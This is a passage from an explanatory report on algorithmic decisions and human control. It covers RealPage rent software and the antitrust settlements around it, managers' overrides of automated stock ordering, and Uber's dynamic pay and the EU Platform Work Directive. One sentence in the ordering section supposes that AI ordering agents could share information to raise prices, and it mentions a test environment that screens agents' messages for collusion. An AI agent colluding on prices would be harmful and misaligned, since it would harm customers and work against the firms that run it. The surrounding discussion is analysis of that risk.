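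The researchers first compared adopters with other buildings of similar quality in the same area. During the recession, from 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents and filled more of their flats. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordination can explain the pattern in the recovery, but landlords who were coordinating would have had no reason to undercut their rivals in the recession. The researchers conclude that the software made rents respond faster to demand. For tenants, this meant cheaper flats during the recession, and fewer flats left empty because the rent was too high.

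The finding also fits poorly with RealPage's marketing. The Justice Department quotes the company's promise of "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", even in a falling market. But in the one severe slump in the data, RealPage's customers seem to have cut rents more than other landlords.

RealPage, which sold YieldStar, and the Rainmaker Group, which sold Lease Rent Options (LRO), dominated this market until December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim used this split to look for coordination. Buildings using one of the programs charged higher rents and had more vacancies where more of their neighbours used the same program. The number of neighbours using the other program made no statistically significant difference. If landlords had only been reacting faster to strong demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Local costs could still have produced the pattern,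 for example if the program was popular in places where running a building was becoming more expensive.

The researchers therefore also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. From this they calculated how far above cost each landlord would set the rent if it maximised only its own profit, and how far if all users of a program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting the correct markup from the rent should leave a plausible figure for costs. Joint maximisation fitted better among users of the same program, but the researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

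The two markups differed by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019. RealPage's programs priced about 4.2 million flats, so the difference comes to $1.26 billion a year, less than the paper's own rounded total of $1.5 billion.

This is good evidence that rents looked coordinated, but Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the algorithm, and they make no claim about whether anyone broke the law. When they tested YieldStar and LRO together after RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the result was not significant, perhaps because RealPage kept the two programs separate. The data end just before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020.

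Two arguments make the $25 estimate look less worrying. In the preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooled information can change rents without collusion. For example, a landlord that learns from rivals' leases that demand is stronger than expected may raise the rent purely in its own interest. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue, according to a PYMNTS article, that landlords with nearly full buildings have little to gain from coordinating. In the earlier example, a landlord that undercuts the other has only eight empty flats to fill, so it can't take many tenants. This may well explain why the estimate is so small, but it also implies that landlords with nearly full buildings weren't competing very hard in the first place.

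Calder-Wang and Kim know of only one earlier study that looked for algorithmic collusion in real markets, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), who studied petrol stations in Germany. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in the stations' pricing. After adoption, prices rose in markets with two competing stations but not where a station had no competitor. If the software had only been better at finding the most profitable price, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so the increase seems to have come from weaker competition. But a sudden change in pricing doesn't identify the company that supplied the software, so the study is weaker evidence on the danger of a shared adviser.

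### The government's case and the company's defence

The Justice Department alleged that landlords had agreed to share private data for use in setting one another's rents, and had agreed with RealPage to use its software in a way that aligned those rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, where the company estimated its share at 80% or more. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the suit.

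Much of the evidence consists of remarks by the people involved, which show what some of them hoped for or believed but not how much rents rose. A RealPage executive told a landlord that rivals' data could help it find days for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". A customer wrote of a RealPage product that used other subscribers' data, "That's classic price fixing". Landlords also had some direct contact with each other. According to the Justice Department, Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, gave a competitor, Willow Bridge, its standard auto-accept settings on request.

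RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says that a building's own supply and demand affect its recommendations much more than competitors' rents do, and that it uses other landlords' data in aggregated, anonymised form to estimate how tenants respond to prices. It also says the data have historically pushed rents down, as The Real Deal (2025) reports. Calder-Wang and Kim's results support this claim for the recession but not for the recovery. Anonymity doesn't answer the main objection, because in the two-landlord example neither landlord needs to know whose leases went into the recommendation, provided that both receive it.

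In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents. It could still train its models on such data if the data was at least a year old, but the models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that auto-accept would stay off unless a user turned it on.

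RealPage can therefore go on advising two landlords in the same street, as long as it does not use one landlord's current leases to advise the other. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, thanking the Justice Department for its willingness to "bless the legality" of the company's past and planned changes to its products.

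The settlement needed a judge's approval. In *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), published in May, the Justice Department answered eight public comments and stood by the terms. A July filing by the Justice Department (2026) in the same case refers to the RealPage judgment as "entered", which suggests that the judge has approved it. This is not conclusive, because the filing concerns another company's settlement and mentions the RealPage judgment only in passing. The court entered a *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar in March.

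The renters' class action has also ended in settlements. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved them, according to a filing of 15 October. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* explains that they cover people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The nearly $360 million would repay about three and a half months of the estimated overcharge of $25 a month on 4.2 million flats. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

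The states that joined the federal case are still pursuing RealPage. The company has argued that its federal settlement leaves them nothing to sue over, but the states dispute this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia has its own suit, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

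Legislators in some places have gone further than the settlement. In 2024, San Francisco and Philadelphia banned rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data. New York State followed in October 2025 with a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, signed the same month, covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry and also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price. The coercion clause protects people who want to override the recommendation, so it may help a small business under pressure from its software supplier, but it helps a tenant only if the landlord wanted to charge less.

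### The landlord's choice and the tenant's

Landlords chose this software, paid for it and could stop using it, though some may have felt they had little choice. RealPage's promotional material quoted one who shuddered at the disadvantage of going without YieldStar when others had it. But in the two-landlord example, a landlord does best by charging $1,500 while the other follows the program. A landlord who fears being the only one without the software is probably thinking of its forecasts, which would also be valuable in a competitive market.

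Within a landlord's company, the head office chose the software and could turn on auto-accept, while building managers had to justify disagreeing with it. The Justice Department alleges that RealPage's advisers acted as a "check and balance" on these managers. If anyone on the landlord's side lost control over rents, it was the managers, who showed people round the flats and knew which ones were hard to let.

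There is little sign so far that large landlords can no longer manage without shared data. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats, has its own pricing program. A settlement described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) bars that program from using other landlords' private data or pooling data from different owners, even when Willow Bridge manages buildings for both. The company will have to set rents with less information than before, but it can still use its own program. A small landlord who has relied on RealPage for ten years might find the change harder.

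Unlike landlords, tenants can't opt out of the software, and they may not know which buildings use it. They can refuse a flat, and their main protection is that each landlord worries about losing them to another. Someone who visits five buildings appears to have five competing offers. If all five rents come from the same program, drawing on the same lease data, the tenant still chooses the flat but loses much of the benefit of comparing prices.

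Tenants in other buildings may pay more as well. If most landlords in a neighbourhood raise their rents together, a landlord who has never used the software can raise rents too and still have apartments that look like good value.

Making landlords review each recommendation more carefully would not solve this problem. A landlord who studies the advice to charge $1,600 has good reason to accept it if they expect the neighbour to receive and follow the same advice. Tenants need the two landlords to decide independently, and requiring a person to approve each rent doesn't guarantee that.

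## Automated stock ordering and the store manager's override

When software orders a shop's stock, the retailer bears most of the cost of a bad order, whereas tenants pay the rents that software recommends to landlords. Researchers can therefore test whether human choice is worth keeping by checking whether the retailer earns more when its staff can override the software. Two large field experiments gave opposite answers overall, but both found that human input was most useful for fairly new products.

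### From a forecast to an order

In automated replenishment, software decides when a shop needs more stock and how much to order. It uses past sales to estimate how much customers will buy before the next delivery and how uncertain that estimate is. It then sets a target stock level, subtracts the stock that the shop already has or is waiting for, and orders the rest. If the target is 100 cases of rice, with 20 in the shop and 60 on a lorry, the software orders 20.

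The target depends on whether it is worse to run out or to have stock left over. Suppose a sandwich costs a shop $2, sells for $5 and is worthless at the end of the day. One more sandwich earns $3 if someone buys it and loses $2 if nobody does, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 40%. The shop should stop at the quantity that covers the whole day's demand 60% of the time. In general, the best order $Q^*$ for such an item satisfies

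$$P(\text{demand} \le Q^*) = \frac{\text{price} - \text{cost}}{\text{price}} = \frac{5-2}{5} = 0.6$$

If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best order is 60. It earns an average of $90 a day, compared with $50 if the shop orders 100. The shop will run out on 40% of days, however, which may look like a mistake to a manager who sees an empty shelf.

### When an override helps

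Suppose the manager hears that a school next door is holding a sports day, which will move demand to between 50 and 150. The sales records don't contain this information. The same calculation as before now gives a best order of 110. The table shows the average profit from three possible orders.

| Sandwiches ordered | Ordinary day | Sports day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $90 | $178 |
| 85 | $74 | $224 |
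| 110 | $30 | $240 |

Raising the order from 60 to 110 earns about $62 more if the sports day goes ahead and loses $60 if rain stops it, so the manager needs to be right about half the time for the larger order to pay. If the chances are even, the best order is 85.

On an ordinary day, a manager with no special information who orders 40 or 80 on a hunch earns $80 on average instead of $90. The manager's gain on one sports day offsets the losses from about six such hunches. Moving the order by 5 costs only about 60 cents, but the loss grows with the square of the change.

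Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, give a more general test. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in the software's forecast and $\eta$ is the manager's change to it, the variance of the error after the change is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

The manager's changes always add noise of their own, $\sigma_\eta^2$. They make the forecast less noisy overall only if they offset enough of the software's errors, which requires a covariance with those errors below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$. So a manager who knows about sports days can still make the forecasts worse by acting on too many hunches in between.

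### Car parts, supermarkets and Zara

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes it as a randomised trial involving the retailer's corporate buyers. The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

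The later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covered 17,476 products and 24 buyers at a spare-parts chain. This time, allowing overrides raised profits by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The buyers' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast error but removed 4,130, so they easily passed the test above.

The results may differ because these buyers changed only the forecast, and an algorithm still calculated the order. In the sandwich example, the manager would tell the software to expect 50 more customers and leave it to calculate that the shop needs 110 sandwiches. The manager can then use what they know about the sports day without having to weigh waste against lost sales. But the two experiments may have differed in other ways that mattered more.

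The gains from overrides were very uneven. The 20% of products with the highest gross profit the year before accounted for 97% of the net benefit, though they had also earned 83% of all gross profit. On 70% of products, overrides either lost money or made no clear difference. The buyers reduced the average squared forecast error by about 60% for growing products, which were only 3% of the total, but hardly changed it for established ones.

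There is a good case for removing human choice for most products, because the software alone does at least as well on them, and a good financial case for keeping it for the rest. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found similarly mixed results in about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm.

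The sports-day order is an increase, so it belongs to the riskier group. A real event justifies this increase, but a buyer's optimism or a salesperson's insistence might have led to the same order. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides can do harm when managers are responding to pressure from others or to badly designed incentives.

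Some overrides reveal a fault in the software. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) studied 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Managers consistently changed the software's advice by moving orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones, which spreads out the work of unpacking and shelving. An analyst who looked only at the cost of stock might have missed this benefit and treated the changes as disobedience.

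Managers also override software out of habit. At the fashion chain Zara, software recommends price cuts during clearance sales, and a manager for each country makes the final decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) report in *Believing in Analytics* that a 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. After the wider launch, though, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops accepted only 61.0% of the software's recommendations, and managers at franchises accepted 46.4%.

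Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended keeping unchanged. Before the software arrived, they had usually marked down anything selling too slowly to run out before the end of the sale, and many seem to have continued doing so. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Zara already paid managers in proportion to revenue, so bad incentives don't explain their choices.

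Zara then added a revenue measure to the managers' screens, which had no significant effect. It later added a reference point to help them interpret the measure, after which acceptance at the franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points. This was less coercive than making managers justify every rejection, as RealPage allegedly did, because they remained as free to disagree as before. Here too, managers who accepted a recommendation may not have agreed with it, since Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not observe what price they would have chosen without it.

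### AI agents that place the orders

These experiments tested people against older kinds of software, which calculate from past sales and cannot use written information such as a notice about a sports day. Large language models can read such notices, so some of what managers used to add may no longer require a person.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom test of this in which 69 participants managed stock in a simulation based on real sales of H&M clothes. The table gives profit as a share of what a retailer would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

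| Who advised and who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard formula decided alone | 0.376 |
| Formula advised, person decided | 0.466 |
| Formula advised, language model decided | 0.482 |
| Formula and language model advised, person decided | 0.534 |
| Language model decided, person gave guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved on both automated versions when they made the final decision. When they could only give occasional guidance, the results were slightly worse than letting the language model decide alone. A firm that moves its managers from ordering to supervising may therefore lose much of what they contribute, although Baek and colleagues note that better ways of giving guidance could change this.

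Some of the simulated orders never arrived. The formula counted them as stock in transit indefinitely, so it kept ordering too little. The language model sometimes detected this, and participants often corrected it by ordering more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and to seasonal changes.

Baek and colleagues observe that people helped by using the same kind of reasoning that the language model had used to improve on the formula. People were useful because their mistakes differed from the model's. That advantage could shrink as models improve, and the model used in the classroom, Gemini 3 Flash, is no longer close to the best available. The simulation also gave everyone the same written information, but a real manager can find out more, for example by going next door to ask about the sports day.

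Ordering is harder when several firms depend on each other. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, a shop orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. If the shop sells a few more cases than usual, it may order extra to rebuild its stock. The wholesaler sees a larger jump and orders even more. By the time the orders reach the factory, a small change in sales has become a large swing in production, called the bullwhip effect. Players make it worse by forgetting about beer that is already on its way.

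In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models. In the best arrangement, the models' costs were up to 80% lower than student teams' costs. Some of that advantage may come from the agents sharing data, since players in the ordinary game cannot communicate.

The agents also placed different orders in repeated games, even when customers bought exactly the same amounts, and the differences grew from the shop back to the factory. Asking a model for several answers and combining them did not fix this inconsistency. Further training reduced it, as did simple limits such as a fixed budget, which stopped an agent that had run out of beer from placing a panic order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) notes that language models, like people,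 fail to count everything already on order.

Those limits give people some control without requiring anyone to approve each order, but someone still has to decide what the limits should be and whom they should benefit. Agents that share information can smooth out orders, but they could also use it to raise prices, as critics say landlords' software did. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test environment in which AI agents run every company in a supply chain, screens the agents' messages for proposals to collude.

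### Whether managers still notice

A store manager has reason to ask a local school about its calendar only if the answer can change the stock order. If the retailer stops accepting overrides, or makes them too much trouble, managers may stop asking. This loss would not show up in their acceptance rate, which would appear to improve as they overrode fewer orders.

This prediction is plausible but has little direct evidence. The field experiments measured profits and forecasts, and most experiments on skill loss studied other kinds of work. Overrides have not become rare everywhere, either. In the later car-parts experiment, buyers changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, which was, if anything, too often.

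Better software makes it harder for an override to help. By the formula above, overrides help only if the correlation between the manager's changes and the software's errors is below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta/\sigma_\varepsilon$. If the changes are typically half as large as the errors, the correlation must be below −0.25. If the software improves until its errors are only as large as the changes, the threshold falls to −0.5. A manager whose overrides helped last year can therefore make orders worse this year with no loss of skill, unless they learn to intervene less.

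Local knowledge can also be built into the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite van Donselaar's supermarket study among several cases in which researchers improved an algorithm after learning why people deviated from it. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method that trains a forecasting model on human judgements as well as data. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the method was more accurate than established ways of combining the two, including letting people adjust the forecast afterwards.

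The software has to ask the manager why they changed an order, because ordinary sales records are a poor substitute for the manager's reasons. If the shop orders 60 sandwiches on the sports day, it will sell at most 60, even if 140 people wanted one, and the records will show a good day with no sign of the event. If the manager orders 110 and sells 100, the records will show a jump in sales without its cause, and the software may wrongly forecast another one for the next week.

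Some of this knowledge may never reach a database. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) notes that much of the information needed for ordering exists only in people's memories and in informal rules such as "double before holidays". The rule is crude, but the person who follows it may know which holidays affect demand on that street. If that person leaves and the firm never wrote this knowledge down, the firm loses it whether or not ordering is automated.

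### Two weeks without the ordering system

In spring 2025, hackers broke into two British retailers, the Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S). Both shut down systems to contain the attack and had to order food without them.

At the Co-op, the shutdown hit the system that sends food orders to suppliers. The Co-op's digital chief, Rob Elsey, told MPs that store ordering ran on emergency plans for two weeks (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Depots went back to manual processes. The shops stayed open, but they had more empty shelves each day (Sillars, *Co-op updates on recovery after cyber attack forced empty shelves*, 2025). On 14 May, the Co-op announced that the ordering system was fully online again (Co-op, *Cyber Incident*, 2025).

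While supplies were short, the Co-op gave priority to what it called lifeline stores. One was on the Scottish island of Islay, where the Co-op is the only large grocery shop, according to The Record. The sandwich formula counts a missed sale as a $3 loss at any store. People at the Co-op decided that an empty shelf on Islay was worse than one in a city with a rival supermarket nearby. Even if they had programmed that priority into the software, someone would still have had to choose it.

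Greencore, a sandwich maker that supplies M&S, took orders with pen and paper. Its chief executive, Dalton Philips, said it had lost its usual detailed forecasts and was sending a fifth more food to be safe, according to the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack*. This was reasonable, because the best order can rise when demand is less certain. If a good forecast puts demand between 40 and 60 sandwiches, the best order is 52, and about four go to waste on average. If demand could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best order is 60, and 18 go to waste on average. S&P Global (2025) reported that M&S had extra waste and delivery costs from working manually, as well as less food on its shelves.

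The outages show that both chains depended heavily on their systems, and that people could keep a reduced service going for weeks. They do not isolate the effect of losing automated orders. M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance, but that figure includes losses from weeks without online clothing sales. The outages also do not show that staff had lost skills, because even very capable managers would struggle to restock hundreds of shops without normal communication with depots and suppliers.

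Staff did the manual work partly from memory. Philips said the work had reverted to "how it was 25 years ago". Archie Norman, M&S's chairman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that shop staff had worked in ways they hadn't used for 30 years, and that he was old enough to remember clipboards. A chain where nobody remembers manual methods would need written procedures and practice. The Co-op had paper systems ready, but its company secretary, Dominic Kendal-Ward, said the important thing was how often a firm tested them. Norman said retailers cannot really afford the duplicate systems that banks run in case one fails.

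The most profitable way to use overrides may weaken the ability to order by hand when the software fails. It leaves routine goods such as milk, bread and toilet paper to the software, so buyers practise only on new or high-earning products. In an outage, staff would have to order the routine goods too. A retailer could have its managers order these goods by hand a few days a year, with the software's advice hidden. In the sandwich example, an error of 20 sandwiches on such a day would cost the shop $10.

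## Ride-hailing and delivery work assigned by algorithm

Unlike a store manager, who can change an order drawn up by software, an Uber driver can turn down a trip but can't change its price. Uber's software also decides which driver gets the offer. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Ride-hailing drivers and couriers usually choose when to log in and which jobs to accept, but how much control those choices give them is disputed.

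### One offer, from request to rating

When a passenger orders a car, software looks for available drivers nearby. It doesn't always choose the closest one, because matching several passengers and drivers at once can shorten the total wait. Suppose one driver is two minutes from a passenger at the station and three minutes from one at the hospital, while a second driver is four minutes from the station and nine from the hospital. Sending the first driver to the station and the second to the hospital makes the total wait 11 minutes. Swapping the assignments cuts it to seven. The first driver may notice only that someone else got the passenger at the station.

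Platforms keep most of their matching rules secret, but company statements and court cases have revealed some details. In 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*). In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders because its system cut their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

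Software sets the pay too. In Britain, Uber used to calculate the fare from distance and duration and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", which varies the fare and the driver's pay separately. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

The offer then appears on the driver's phone for a few seconds. A British Uber driver sees what the trip pays but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. The British union federation TUC (2026) reports that on some jobs even the pay is unclear when workers have to decide whether to accept. A Colorado law requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip.

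What happens on the trip can affect whether the driver gets another. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 if their ratings fell too low or if its systems suspected fraud, such as accepting trips with no intention of completing them.

It is much less certain that simply declining an offer leads to fewer or worse offers later, though many drivers believe it does. One told Binns and colleagues that after rejecting two trips, a driver starts to wonder, "Is the system trying to ignore me?", and takes the next one whether it suits them or not. Drivers whose hourly pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to accept a slightly larger share of offers, but that may be because they were getting better ones.

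A driver can hardly tell from experience whether the software imposes longer waits after a declined offer. If offers arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, about 14% of waits last more than 20 minutes. A driver who declines ten offers in a week then has a 77% chance of at least one such wait straight after declining, even if the software ignores refusals. Suspecting a penalty can still change what drivers do. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, report that drivers across a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

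### Pay and waiting after dynamic pricing

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed more than 1.5 million trips made by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use data protection law to obtain their records. The data came from Uber's own systems, not from drivers' memories or screenshots.

Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber pays them only for the drive to the passenger and the trip itself.

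| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Neither measure subtracts fuel, insurance or repairs. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of time drivers were busy, which fell from about 60% before dynamic pricing to 53% after it. Longer waits therefore account for most of the fall in hourly pay. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

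Drivers' results also varied around the average. Of the 114 who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Machine allocation here seems to have made drivers' incomes less alike, the opposite of what the worry about homogenisation would predict.

Uber had already responded to press reports that it was keeping as much as 47% of some fares. A spokesman said such figures did not hold when averaged over a week, and that the company's cut had been stable for many years. The study partly supports this, because Uber's mean cut was still 25%. But the median had risen to 29%, Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger paid.

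A company's average percentage cut per trip can stay stable while its share of total fares grows, if it takes a higher percentage of expensive trips. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it has kept £13 out of £40, or 32.5%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's percentage did rise with the fare. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. The researchers mention adjusting drivers' pay for inflation but not this figure, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices.

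American records show a similar gap between fares and pay. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects ride-hailing data for labour organisers, covers 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60, or 55%, plus $2.82 in tips. Some of the rest may have gone on taxes and other fees.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on more than 60 details of one year's trips, such as distance and time of day, then used it to predict pay in a later year. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

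| Year of training data | Accuracy for 2023 | Accuracy for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | −20.1 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.0 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | – | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers learned about pay over the years may no longer help them. But a model trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 quite well, which would be surprising if dynamic pricing had broken the link between a trip and its pay. The worst prediction failures may come from changes in Uber's records, because they report that one field stopped showing the passenger's fare in February 2022 and showed it again a year later. The model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to relearn the system, as the researchers acknowledge.

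The 258 drivers volunteered their data, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so. They are also a small sample of Britain's Uber drivers, who number about 100,000. The study can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes at the time. Drivers complained of a recruitment drive that brought in thousands of newcomers, and more drivers competing for the same passengers would lengthen drivers' waits under any pricing system. The findings on Uber's cut are more reliable, since the new system directly causes the cut to vary from trip to trip.

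### What the right to refuse is worth

Drivers have some freedoms that most employees lack. They can log off to collect a child from school, or refuse a trip to the far side of town, without asking anyone. Some platforms also manage workers more gently than others. According to an ethnographic study by Kusk and Bossen (2022), cited by Binns and colleagues, algorithmic management of couriers at Wolt, a food delivery app, was less "harsh" and "despotic" than at Uber.

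The right to refuse a job is less useful to a driver when the next offer takes longer to arrive. Suppose a typical job pays £8 and takes 20 minutes. With an average wait of five minutes between jobs, a driver earns £8 every 25 minutes, or £19.20 an hour. At that rate, 20 minutes of the driver's time is worth £6.40, so it makes sense to refuse a 20-minute job that pays £5. If the average wait grows to 20 minutes, the driver earns £12 an hour and 20 minutes is worth £4, so it makes sense to accept the £5 job, even though the driver still has the same right to refuse it.

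Uber doesn't pay drivers while they wait, so waiting drivers cost it very little, and having more of them means passengers get cars sooner. One driver at a research workshop suggested that Uber advise people which hours to work. Some drivers would apparently accept a little less flexibility for less waiting.

Drivers also cannot make a counter-offer, whereas a landlord who disagrees with rent-setting software can enter a different rent. One driver who challenged Uber's cut recalled being told that anyone who had seen the price and taken the trip had accepted it. That is fair for a single trip, but accepting a trip doesn't mean agreeing to the rules that produced the offer, and drivers had no say in those. TUC argues that dynamic pay continually tests how little workers will accept. Uber's stated interest in drivers' behavioural patterns is consistent with that argument, but also with an attempt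 to send drivers trips they like.

In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp interviews Vladimir, a London driver who started with Uber in 2016 and used to calculate exactly what he would earn by entering mileage and time into a spreadsheet. He still has the skill, but the calculation stopped working when Uber abandoned the pay formula, so practice would not make it work again.

Drivers therefore have a lot of control over when they work but very little over the terms. Choosing the hours may matter most to a driver who has another income. But low pay can take away that choice too, by forcing a driver who is paying off a car to work long hours.

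### How drivers learn the system and resist it

Drivers use their own judgment alongside the app. Binns and colleagues describe earlier research in which drivers used online forums to work out how platforms assign jobs. They also describe a study in Jakarta by Qadri and D'Ignazio (2022), which found that drivers develop their own ways of judging demand across the city. These sometimes complement the platform's picture of the market and sometimes contradict it.

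Because fares were kept secret from them, some British drivers asked their passengers what they had paid. One learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Drivers found such conversations awkward, and Uber has since banned them.

Drivers have more power over the software when they act together. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) examines how drivers can move Uber's prices by coordinating, and compares price estimates with the times when passengers got off their planes at Reagan National Airport in Washington. If drivers near an airport log off just before a flight lands, the software raises the price because there are many passengers and few cars. The drivers can then log back on and take the better-paid trips. The tactic raises fares for passengers, and it is fragile because any driver who logs on early can take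 passengers while the others wait.

It works only if drivers' pay rises with the fare. Dynamic pricing separated the two in Britain, so a shortage there might now raise the fare more than it raises pay. The change may have weakened one of the few ways drivers could influence the price.

Legal action has achieved more lasting results. The data requests behind the Oxford study are one example, and the *FairFare* project influenced Colorado's disclosure law. In France, 171 Uber drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which passed their complaints to the French data protection regulator. The case went to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and in August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company nearly €825 million for the automated suspensions. Uber has appealed.

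### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives platform workers rights against automated management, so they don't have to win them case by case. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor and make decisions about them, including how those systems judge their performance. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also have a person review significant automated decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

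Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. They must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel to talk to each other and organise. If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Lithuania's parliament approved its law by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, ELTA reported the day before the deadline in *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The changes take effect in January.

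Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions fear some countries will use the process to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

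Countries that meet the deadline may still change little. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said the country was adopting the directive in minimal form and would not force anyone to become an employee (Tähismaa, *Valitsus*, 2026). The ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt expected no serious changes from the Estonian bill, according to *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

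### What a human reviewer can change

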